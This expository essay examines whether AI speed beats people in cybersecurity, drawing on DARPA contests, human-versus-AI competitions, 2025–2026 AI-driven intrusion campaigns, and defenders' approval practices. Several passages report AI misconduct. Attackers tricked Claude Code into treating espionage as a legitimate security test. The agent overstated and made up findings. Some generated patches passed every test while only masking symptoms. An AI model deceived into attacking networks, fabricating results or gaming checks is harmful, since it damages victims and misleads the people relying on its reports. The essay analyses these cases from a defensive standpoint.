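### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest from the third-place team's point of view. DARPA gave each team 64 powerful servers and physically cut the servers off from the people who had programmed them. The final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, so each round lasted about six minutes.

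DARPA made the task easier by running the programs on a simplified operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from them, compared with more than 300 on Linux. All the machines received the same programs. A machine scored points for proving flaws in its rivals' copies and for keeping its own copies safe. It scored less if its patches broke a program or slowed it down. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that DARPA also gave each machine's patches to its rivals, which could look for weaknesses in them or copy them.

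The winner was Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, which received $2 million. A serious failure midway through the contest stopped Mayhem from finding new attacks, but Mayhem kept its lead by defending the programs it already had.

Mechanical Phish came third, although it proved flaws in 15 programs and the next best machine managed only 11. A machine lost some of its defence points for one round when it installed a patch, and the team had programmed Mechanical Phish to install patches as soon as they were ready. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later simulated other strategies. If the machine had patched a program only after finding a way to attack it, it would have won with 271,506 points. If it had neither patched nor attacked anything, it would have scored 255,678, slightly more than it actually did. These results depend on assumptions about when rivals would have attacked, but they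 suggest that the machine lost because it quickly carried out a bad decision that no person could change once the final had begun.

In a statement published on the day of the final, Mike Walker, who ran the contest, called it "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible" (DARPA, 2016). The contest showed that a machine could find, prove and repair flaws in unfamiliar programs by itself. But the seven machines together exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, and they played only each other, so the final couldn't show whether they were better than people.

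### Mayhem against human teams

The next day, Mayhem played against people in the annual contest that the hacking conference DEF CON holds for some of the world's best security teams. The organisers had based the 2016 contest on DARPA's format so that the winning machine could take part. Play lasted about 48 hours. Walker thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes, but he told DARPA (2016), "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

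Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon University's team PPP, had 113,555 (LegitBS, 2016). LegitBS, the group that organised the contest, also reports that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during play. Brumley, who heads ForAllSecure and was PPP's mentor, says Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

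The small gap at the bottom of the table may make Mayhem look better than it was. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mechanical Phish would have earned 94% as many points by doing nothing as it could have with its best strategy. If the DEF CON rules also gave passive teams most of the points, a machine could finish close to a human team without being nearly as good at finding flaws.

Several players explain Mayhem's result in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast. One reason was the choice of programs. As PPP's captain remembers it, the machines' final had around 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had a dozen at most, all very hard. With a dozen programs and 48 hours, a team could spend four hours on each even if everyone worked on the same one. People therefore had enough time to think, and a machine gained little from being able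 to search a hundred programs at once.

Another reason was a mistake in the data the organisers gave each team. This data was a record of the network traffic the team's programs received, which helps players see how others are attacking them. At DEF CON, the record swapped the sender and the receiver. The human players noticed the error and corrected it. Mayhem could not make sense of the traffic until Alex Rebert, who led the team behind it, spent much of a night fixing the problem. Mayhem would not have found this mistake however fast it ran, because nobody had programmed it to look for errors in the rules of the game.

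This also means DEF CON was not a clean test of a machine against people. Mayhem had technical problems that a better-prepared contest would have avoided, and people helped it with at least one of them. A player who had worked on both contests said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done under equal conditions.

On some problems, Mayhem was better than the best people. PPP's players found a flaw that they thought would be very awkward to exploit, and Mayhem used it against the team while one player was still working on it. Brumley writes that Mayhem worked out how in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of exact details that were too complicated for a person. Mayhem's patches were also good enough for PPP and other teams to copy.

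Mayhem, like Vinge's fast dog, benefited from speed only on problems it could recognise. Its defeat does not refute the argument from speed and number, because its judgment did not match a person's.

#### People who help a machine

Shellphish, the team that created Mechanical Phish, had qualified for DEF CON as human players, so they could play alongside their machine. It monitored how its human teammates used a program and used their inputs as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the machine, building on human input, found more than half the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered. The team still finished only tenth. Rebert pointed out that it is hard to tell whether such a team's results come from its people or its machine.

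In a later experiment, described in *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) ran a version of Mechanical Phish on 85 programs, and it found 36 bugs by itself. They then let it send small tasks to people with no security expertise, who tried out a program and supplied inputs that reached new parts of it. With this help, the system found 56 bugs.

Here the machine organised the work and used people as tools, which reversed the usual roles. People contributed some understanding of what a program was for, which the machine lacked, but it could continue without their approval. A person can therefore improve a fast system's results without slowing it down, as long as the system has other work to do while it waits.

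### The AI Cyber Challenge

By the time of the AI Cyber Challenge, language models could read and write code. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The most detailed account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the systems' code, the contest's records and conversations with the teams. Several of the researchers had helped build the winning system and others had organised the contest, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

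The final ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. Each system could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers prepared 53 projects from real open-source software, such as Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code. They planted new flaws modelled on old ones, because the old ones might have been described in a language model's training data. The systems had to search all the code in some projects and only a recent change in others.

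Systems could submit four kinds of result:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on another tool's report of a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links all findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Points for everything except bundles fell with time. A correct patch earned 6 points if a system submitted it immediately and 3 at the last minute. Mistakes also lowered scores, but by less. A system lost 6% of its points for a project if half of its submissions there were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. Bundles aside, a system that answered at once and was wrong half the time would therefore score nearly twice as much for the same correct findings as one that made no mistakes but waited until the deadline.

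The organisers chose these weights to reflect how much developer time each submission would save or waste. Because they set the value of speed in advance, the contest could test whether a system could work fast, but not how much speed is worth to software maintainers.

#### Language models and older testing tools

All seven systems used fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzing needs almost no understanding of the program, and adding computers makes it faster. It works poorly on programs that accept only carefully structured inputs. A random change to a PDF file, for example, usually produces a file that the program rejects immediately.

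Language models can help by reading the program's code and working out what kind of input it expects. In most of the systems, a model wrote short scripts that produced suitable test inputs for the fuzzer. Five systems also used models to look for flaws directly. When a model came close to proving a flaw but failed, its attempt could give the fuzzer a good starting point. In some systems, the fuzzer's results also helped the model.

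To make a patch, a system typically went through these steps:

1. A language model reads the crash report and the relevant code, and proposes a change.
2. The system rebuilds the program and runs the proof again to see whether it still crashes.
3. It runs the project's own tests to see whether anything else has broken.
4. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Otherwise, the system submits the patch.

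The teams relied on language models to different degrees. Team Atlanta, which won, combined many independent methods and had eight different patching agents. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, well-defined tasks and gave them to mid-priced models.

### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the 2024 semifinal. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) counts 18 of these, including one that the software's maintainers had found and repaired in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25.

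Published success rates differ because DARPA corrected its count of the planted flaws. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides for the award ceremony, gives 70 flaws, of which the systems found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. The 63 flaws were in the 48 projects that counted towards the score. The organisers left out the other five projects because they lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs to the software. The seven missing flaws may have been in those five projects, but neither source confirms this. DARPA's corrected page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 identified.

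Carney's figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes, many of them for the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, but it includes money that several teams spent on finding the same one, and it leaves out two years of work by the people who built the systems.

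The 45 minutes can't be compared with a human time, because no human teams took part. Security experts with the same language models might have been slower, or might have found the nine planted flaws that every system missed. The contest therefore can't show that autonomous systems are faster than humans who use tools. It was also easier than DEF CON in one respect, since no opponent was trying to exploit the systems' mistakes.

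Zhang and colleagues compared the contest systems with an ordinary fuzzer that they ran alone under laboratory conditions. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often require more structured inputs. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models.

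A fuzzer has speed and numbers but hardly any judgment, so this comparison helps show how much those can do without it. They were enough to find just over half the flaws, and finding most of the rest required a system that could read code.

### Why the best system won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. Much of the difference arose because Team Atlanta's system kept running. The final had seven phases, and the records contain no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third or from third-placed Theori's after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but got few points for patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them.

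A person could probably have fixed some of these problems quickly. In the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA had let people monitor their machines and restart them. Someone who only restarts a stopped system doesn't slow it down, so banning this kind of help made the systems more autonomous but not faster. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that his team had found a serious bug in its own system six hours before the submission deadline. The team fixed it at five in the morning, a few hours before the rules would have forbidden the repair.

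Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place by being more accurate, even though the rules were lenient about mistakes. Theori finished 8.7 points behind after losing 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Carney reports that 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits.

These failures make it hard to compare the systems' abilities by their scores. When a system missed a flaw, it is often unclear from the records whether it lacked the ability to find it or had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably applying basic methods would have finished in the top three. An AI system's speed gives it no advantage over people during the days when it isn't running.

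#### Patches that pass every test

Some patches were wrong even though they passed every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs of all 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running a model from early 2025. For 53 flaws, it wrote at least one patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Experts who read these patches found no correct one for 20 of the 53 flaws. Some patches only hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after an arbitrary number of steps. One patch to an image library prevented a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

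The best systems in the contest did better, but 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits were incorrect. Every patch from Shellphish's system was correct, though it submitted fewer and filtered them strictly.

Reviewing Claude Code's patches took one person-week, or about 45 minutes for each of the 53 flaws. The contest systems took equally long on average to submit a patch, so a maintainer who wanted the same level of checking would double the time for a single repair. Skipping the review would save that time, but at these error rates about one in every five or six accepted patches would be faulty, even from the two leading systems.

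There were seven Java flaws that no system or coding agent patched correctly. Four were endless loops, in which the program gets stuck instead of crashing. The systems relied heavily on crash reports to find the cause of a flaw, and a stuck program provides little information about it. Running the same patching process faster would not supply the missing information, so a better system would need another way to find the cause.

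### Stronger agents against student teams

The finalists used models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, since replaced by much stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues point to striking progress in finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. They expect stronger models to make simpler and more autonomous systems possible. They also think combining models with older tools will remain useful, because models still make things up and can give different answers to the same question.

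Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, a university contest allowed AI agents to be compared with people. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) organised the 24-hour event, which had 95 participants and 17 new problems worth 7,700 points, and describe it in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They studied 41 of the participants, who could use an AI assistant, and tested 12 autonomous agents on the same problems. Each agent combined one of four designs with one of three Claude models.

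The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It cost $96.32 to run. Tang and colleagues report that advanced agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total working time. Mayhem had finished last ten years earlier, though against far stronger opponents.

People, rather than the AI, often limited the human teams. Many gave their assistant vague instructions or left out information it needed, and some beginners kept asking the same question, hoping for a better answer. The autonomous agents avoided these problems because they wrote their own instructions and ran their own tools. This supports the premise that a person can hold back a human-plus-tool team, but here people did so mainly by using the tool badly and only partly by being slow.

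Participants' scores depended heavily on their skill. Those who knew a lot about both security and AI generally scored highest, and one human team beat every agent. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 of the 41 had practically no knowledge of security contests, so the result is weak evidence about professional teams. The participants also had to work through a chat program, which may explain some of the agents' advantage. The agent that placed second was the best of 12 versions, and someone choosing an agent before the contest might not have picked it.

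Agents also had trouble with some problems that required a lot of interaction with another program but were manageable for people, while people struggled with others that the agents could solve. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting an agent work by itself most of the time, while a person occasionally redirects it and checks its results.

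## Attack and defense at machine speed in real networks

DARPA's contests gave every machine the same programs and rules, and none of the machines served customers. In a live network, an attacker usually loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, while the defenders have to keep a hospital or a bank running as they respond. Even if both sides have equally fast AI, it may therefore help one side more than the other.

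### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group tricked the agent into treating the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

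Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made three main decisions:

1. whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it
2. whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network
3. which data to take

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Even if the person took 10 minutes and Claude only an hour, removing the person would have shortened the job by 14%. At the same rates, one operator could have kept about seven intrusions going at once. Nobody could have approved every action, because the campaign made several requests per second at its peak.

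These hackers were therefore humans using a tool, and they lost little speed by keeping the decisions they cared about. They did lose time to Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

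The 80–90% figure is an estimate based on the pace and volume of requests, so it measures how much the AI did, useful or not. Anthropic can see only what happens in Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, hackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX is a program that directs a team of AI agents, running on any model, to carry out a penetration test, which is an attempt to break into a network with its owner's permission. The developer published ARTEX for anyone to use, and some people used it without the network owners' permission.

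*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's account of the best-documented case. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese government used ARTEX AI agents against hundreds of organisations. Most attempts failed, but in several cases the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access (powers like an administrator's) in less than three hours.

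The developer of ARTEX stopped publishing its code on October 8. By then, people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). ARTEX contains no model weights, but each copy gives its owner a working method for organising the agents, and the developer can't recall the copies. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up work they were already doing.

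Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says hackers' tactics haven't changed, but the tools let them work faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once.

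On December 5, the FBI warned of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The notice calls the technology "super intelligence", which is now US agencies' term for AI in general. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI did not say which agencies the hackers had targeted, and officials blamed technical problems for most of the widespread outages of the preceding weeks. Those outages are therefore poor evidence of what AI attackers can do.

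#### Does anyone still direct the attacks?

Google and the Canadian government seem to disagree about whether AI cyberattacks are fully autonomous yet. In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human in the loop. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that waits for software makers to publish patches, works out what flaw each patch repairs, and attacks systems that still have it. Five days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous", because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

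The two statements are mostly compatible. Google's covers the steps from studying a flaw to breaking in, while Canada's also covers decisions about whom to attack and why. Somebody set up the Russian-language system, and the data it stole pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests a person may have chosen the kind of target.

In both accounts, the attackers are people who use AI to get what they want. The attacks of 2026 are therefore good evidence that people stop approving each step when speed and numbers give them an advantage, but weaker evidence that AI acting alone outpaces people who use tools.

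### How long attack and repair take

| Interval | Time | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| From choosing a target to privileged access | Under 3 hours in several cases | Microsoft |
| From finding a weakness to getting in | 1–4 hours of AI work, 2–10 minutes of human work | Anthropic |
| From a published patch to purported attack programs | Days, and most did not work | Google |
| From the start of a contest task to a submitted patch | 45 minutes on average | DARPA |
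| Patching a flaw in health care | 491 days | ARPA-H, a US health research agency |

The first three figures come from companies that sell AI or security products. Microsoft's figure of three hours describes some of the successful attacks and is not an average. It includes the time it took to get in, so going from first access to privileged access took less than three hours. None of these figures shows how long the same hackers would have needed without AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security states that exploring and exploiting a network can now take minutes instead of days or weeks, but this is a general assessment, not a measurement of particular attacks.

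Google's figure comes from two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Software makers patched them on October 21, and hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. This is high throughput with poor judgment, but an attacker can quickly test the programs and needs only one that works.

Writing the patch can hardly account for most of the 491 days in health care. If a patch took a month to write and AI cut that to 45 minutes, the total would still be about 461 days. The rest of the time goes to testing the patch with a hospital's other equipment, getting approval and finding a time to install it when nobody needs the machine. AI could speed up some of the testing, but a scanner in use all day still has to stop for the installation.

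Publishing a patch also starts a race between attackers, who can use it to find the flaw, and the organizations that need to install it. Suppose attackers need a week to turn a patch into a working attack. A company that installs patches within three days is safe from that attack, while a hospital that takes 491 days is exposed for 484 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three hours, the company is exposed for nearly three days, but the hospital's exposure grows by just over 1%.

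Faster attackers are thus mainly a new problem for organisations that used to patch quickly enough. The hospital was already exposed, and more attackers would threaten it more than faster ones. It may have escaped because there were too few skilled attackers to try every unpatched system. When labour is no longer scarce, attackers can try hundreds of targets even if most attempts fail, as Storm-0940 did.

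Some attacks use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Otto reports that Google counted 22 of these in use in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI probably contributed to the rise, but better detection would also raise the count.

### AI agents and professionals on the same network

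In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and scored their own system, ARTEMIS, on its first ten hours. ARTEMIS has a lead agent that can start any number of other agents. The scoring gave more credit for finding serious flaws and for technically difficult work.

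| | Best professional | ARTEMIS with several models | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1st | 2nd | 7th |
| Score | 111.4 | 95.2 | 53.2 |
| Flaws reported | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Share of reports that were valid | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| Cost per hour | About $60 (US average) | $59 | $18 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals but cost as much per hour as the average professional. The version that cost less than a third as much beat only five. Nearly half of its reports were false alarms, whereas eight of the ten professionals reported none. Ordinary agents did worse than ARTEMIS. OpenAI's Codex finished in under 20 minutes but beat only two of the professionals, so it was fast mostly because it gave up early.

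The study fixed the time, so it compares judgment per hour and can't show how much sooner an AI would finish a given job. ARTEMIS usually took longer between reports than the professionals. It benefited more from parallelism than from speed. It ran almost three agents at once on average and eight at its peak. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent an agent to investigate, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

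Adding more copies of ARTEMIS might not have helped as much as adding more people. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. Ten copies of ARTEMIS, with the same weights and instructions, might have found many of the same flaws as each other.

The agents' abilities also differed from people's in ways that had little to do with speed. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't operate a graphical interface. But only ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose web page modern browsers wouldn't load.

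The IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether ARTEMIS would have got past the network's usual defences. The test also used models from 2025, and later models should do better.

A follow-up to the university contest suggests that a little human help is worth the time it takes. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five problems it had failed to solve. With occasional hints from a person, the agent solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have put it first. On one problem, it used up its budget trying to run a program that its computer could not display, until a person told it to study the code instead. The developers knew in advance where the agent had failed, so this was not a fair rerun of the contest. Still, the person only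 had to notice a dead end and did not approve each step.

### Why defenders wait for people

Security staff receive far more alerts than there are attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates alerts, and the agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Human analysts typically manage 85–90% and 70–80%, though these rates come from general experience rather than the same test.

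Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real attacks. At these rates, the agent would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 263 harmless events. If it immediately disconnected every machine it flagged, it would disconnect about 26 harmless machines for each one under attack. By contrast, an attacker's agent can try 26 wrong passwords before finding the right one and still succeed.

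Analysts would wrongly flag between 198 and 297 of the same 990 harmless events, so giving them every alert wouldn't solve the problem. A person improves the decision mainly by adding information the agent lacks, such as that the flagged computer is about to run payroll.

Defenders can skip approval where a mistake is easy to undo. During the attack that Microsoft linked to Storm-0940, the hackers made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, too many for a person to follow. But Greig reports that account lockouts made up nearly 98% of the activity. A simple automatic rule, written long before the attack, stopped most of these attempts, and at worst it would have locked out an employee for a while. The hackers got into other accounts with stolen credentials that made them look like a service the customers trusted.

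The FBI makes a similar distinction. Constantin reports that it wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing these actions afterwards, but to keep human approval for payments. But isolating systems can disrupt services. Canada's government warned that some of its public web pages might go offline while it applied patches after an intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026).

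People can make some of their decisions before an attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) advises organisations to settle in advance who may isolate an account or a network, and to practise for incidents that unfold in hours rather than days. A manager who already has that authority can act in minutes, whereas a committee that still has to meet might not decide until the attackers have left.

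Defenders also have reasons to restrict their own agents because, unlike attackers, they are responsible for keeping the network safe. CISA and its partners recommend that organisations avoid giving agents unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An attacker who took over a defensive agent would gain whatever powers it had.

Firms that respond to cyberattacks are already struggling to keep up with demand. Greig reports that response firms told Reuters they had seen 30–100% more breaches over a month than in the previous year. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes a consultant who spent a weekend taking calls from affected companies and found that the response firms he called for help had no capacity left. Working faster on each case would help these firms, and so would running more copies of a competent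 AI assistant.

### What defenders can do with the same AI

Defenders can copy agents as easily as attackers can, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds that the copies won't get tired of reading alerts. The experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security measures can largely control the threat from AI agents.

Some of these measures work however fast the attacker is. If an administrator's account requires a physical key as well as a password, an attacker can't get in just by guessing passwords faster. Attackers who try everything at once are also easier to notice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says much of the AI-driven activity is still noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect, but expects it to become more targeted and harder to detect.

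At present, attackers probably gain more than defenders from the same AI, because they can use it without changing how a hospital or a ministry works. Defenders have to change approval rules, replace old equipment and install patches faster, and better models do only part of that work. The attackers' advantage is largest against organisations with weak basic protection and much smaller against those that have automated the responses that cause little disruption and can be reversed.

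Software makers have access to their code before anyone else, an advantage attackers can't copy. A company that spends a week searching a new program with AI agents before release can do so before attackers have a chance to look for flaws, and customers such as hospitals never have to patch the flaws it removes. Searching a program already in use still helps, but each customer then has to test, approve and install a patch for every flaw found.

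## The reply that speed matters only in narrow, well-specified domains

Traders and hackers gain from speed, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such work as exceptional. Their reply to the argument from speed and number takes up a few paragraphs of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and has four steps:

1. Speed is a real human limit, and it explains why machines beat people so badly at chess.
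2. Most work requires neither "high-speed sequential calculations" nor fast reactions, so the limit doesn't matter there.
3. Where a task does require superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build tightly scoped automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.
4. In many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

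They infer that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think AI will be much easier to keep under control if it cannot out-persuade people.

### Chess

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes what happened in chess after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and until at least 2017 he argued that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the critique, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013, some 16 years after Deep Blue's win. The critique presents chess as an early example of what will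 happen in other domains, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an exception.

Speed only partly explains why programs became so good at chess. Braun's program got much stronger when it searched more positions with the same network. But chess also lets a program practise against itself, where mistakes do no harm and the rules determine who won. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess this way, needed only hours to surpass every human. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

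Practice that takes few resources and a clear result may therefore matter as much as fast calculation. AI could overtake humans at a task that offers both, as it did in chess, even if nobody thinks of the task as a test of speed.

### Months of thought in a day

Step 2 covers serial speed as well as reaction time. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether a task requires speed, and speed can be an advantage even when a task doesn't require it. Designing a water treatment plant doesn't require superhuman speed, and an engineering firm may take six months to do it. A mind of equal ability that thought 100 times faster would finish in less than two days.

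By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job saves little time if the rest is slow. If construction takes four years, the city gets its plant only about six months sooner. Step 2 is therefore convincing for tasks that are mostly waiting or physical work, but much less so for tasks that take months because they are hard to think through.

The step also leaves out throughput. The airline could process more refund requests in the same time by running more copies of its refund assistant, even though refund decisions don't need superhuman speed.

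Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to expect slow progress in many fields. Some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale these up rapidly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a system might learn more from each observation. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars can't be the minimum. This weakens the idea of a fixed speed limit on learning, but a better learner still has to wait for the results of the experiments it needs.

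### Why reactor control works

When the temperature, pressure or another reading passes its limit, a reactor's protection system drops control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Engineers could automate this because they knew in advance which readings to worry about, and because the same action is safe in nearly every case. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, but the operators have more time to deal with that.

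Circuit breakers on stock exchanges follow the same pattern. The pattern is harder to apply to a cyberattack on a hospital, where no single action is safe and the system has to work out what is happening before it acts.

Step 3 also assumes that people can separate the fast part of a task from the part that needs judgment, as they can in reactor control. But if the fast part is months of reasoning compressed into a day, a tool for it has to reason about whatever comes up, so it is no longer tightly scoped. People may still be able to control such a tool, but they would need more than a list of dangerous readings.

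### Mathematics is well specified but not narrow

A task is narrow if it involves few kinds of situations and its result matters for little else. It is well specified if its rules and its test of success are complete enough for a machine to check the result. Shutting down a reactor is both narrow and well specified. Judging a flower show is narrow but poorly specified, and running a ministry is neither narrow nor well specified.

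Mathematics is well specified but widely used, from encryption to engineering. In the autumn of 2026, AI produced several proofs that people had sought for decades or longer.

The first concerned two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM) grows roughly with the square of the list's length. The other was that the time needed to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP) grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

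For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps. But the answer to this narrow question affected a whole field, because theorists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster either. Those arguments no longer hold as stated.

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

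On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library of mathematics verified the proof. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including ways to make AI better at making AI. If Yudkowsky is right, well-specified domains are hardly limited to small matters.

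People still contributed to these results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. This doesn't make the theorem any less true, but understanding why a theorem holds is also part of mathematics, and a computer can't check for that the way it can check that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones.

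#### Was it speed?

The proofs are a problem for both sides of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that speed was never the limit in theorem proving or in predicting the shapes of proteins. By the critique's figures, people had stalled at about 40% accuracy on proteins before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, reached about 90%. People were far from the best possible result in both fields, although neither field resembles chess.

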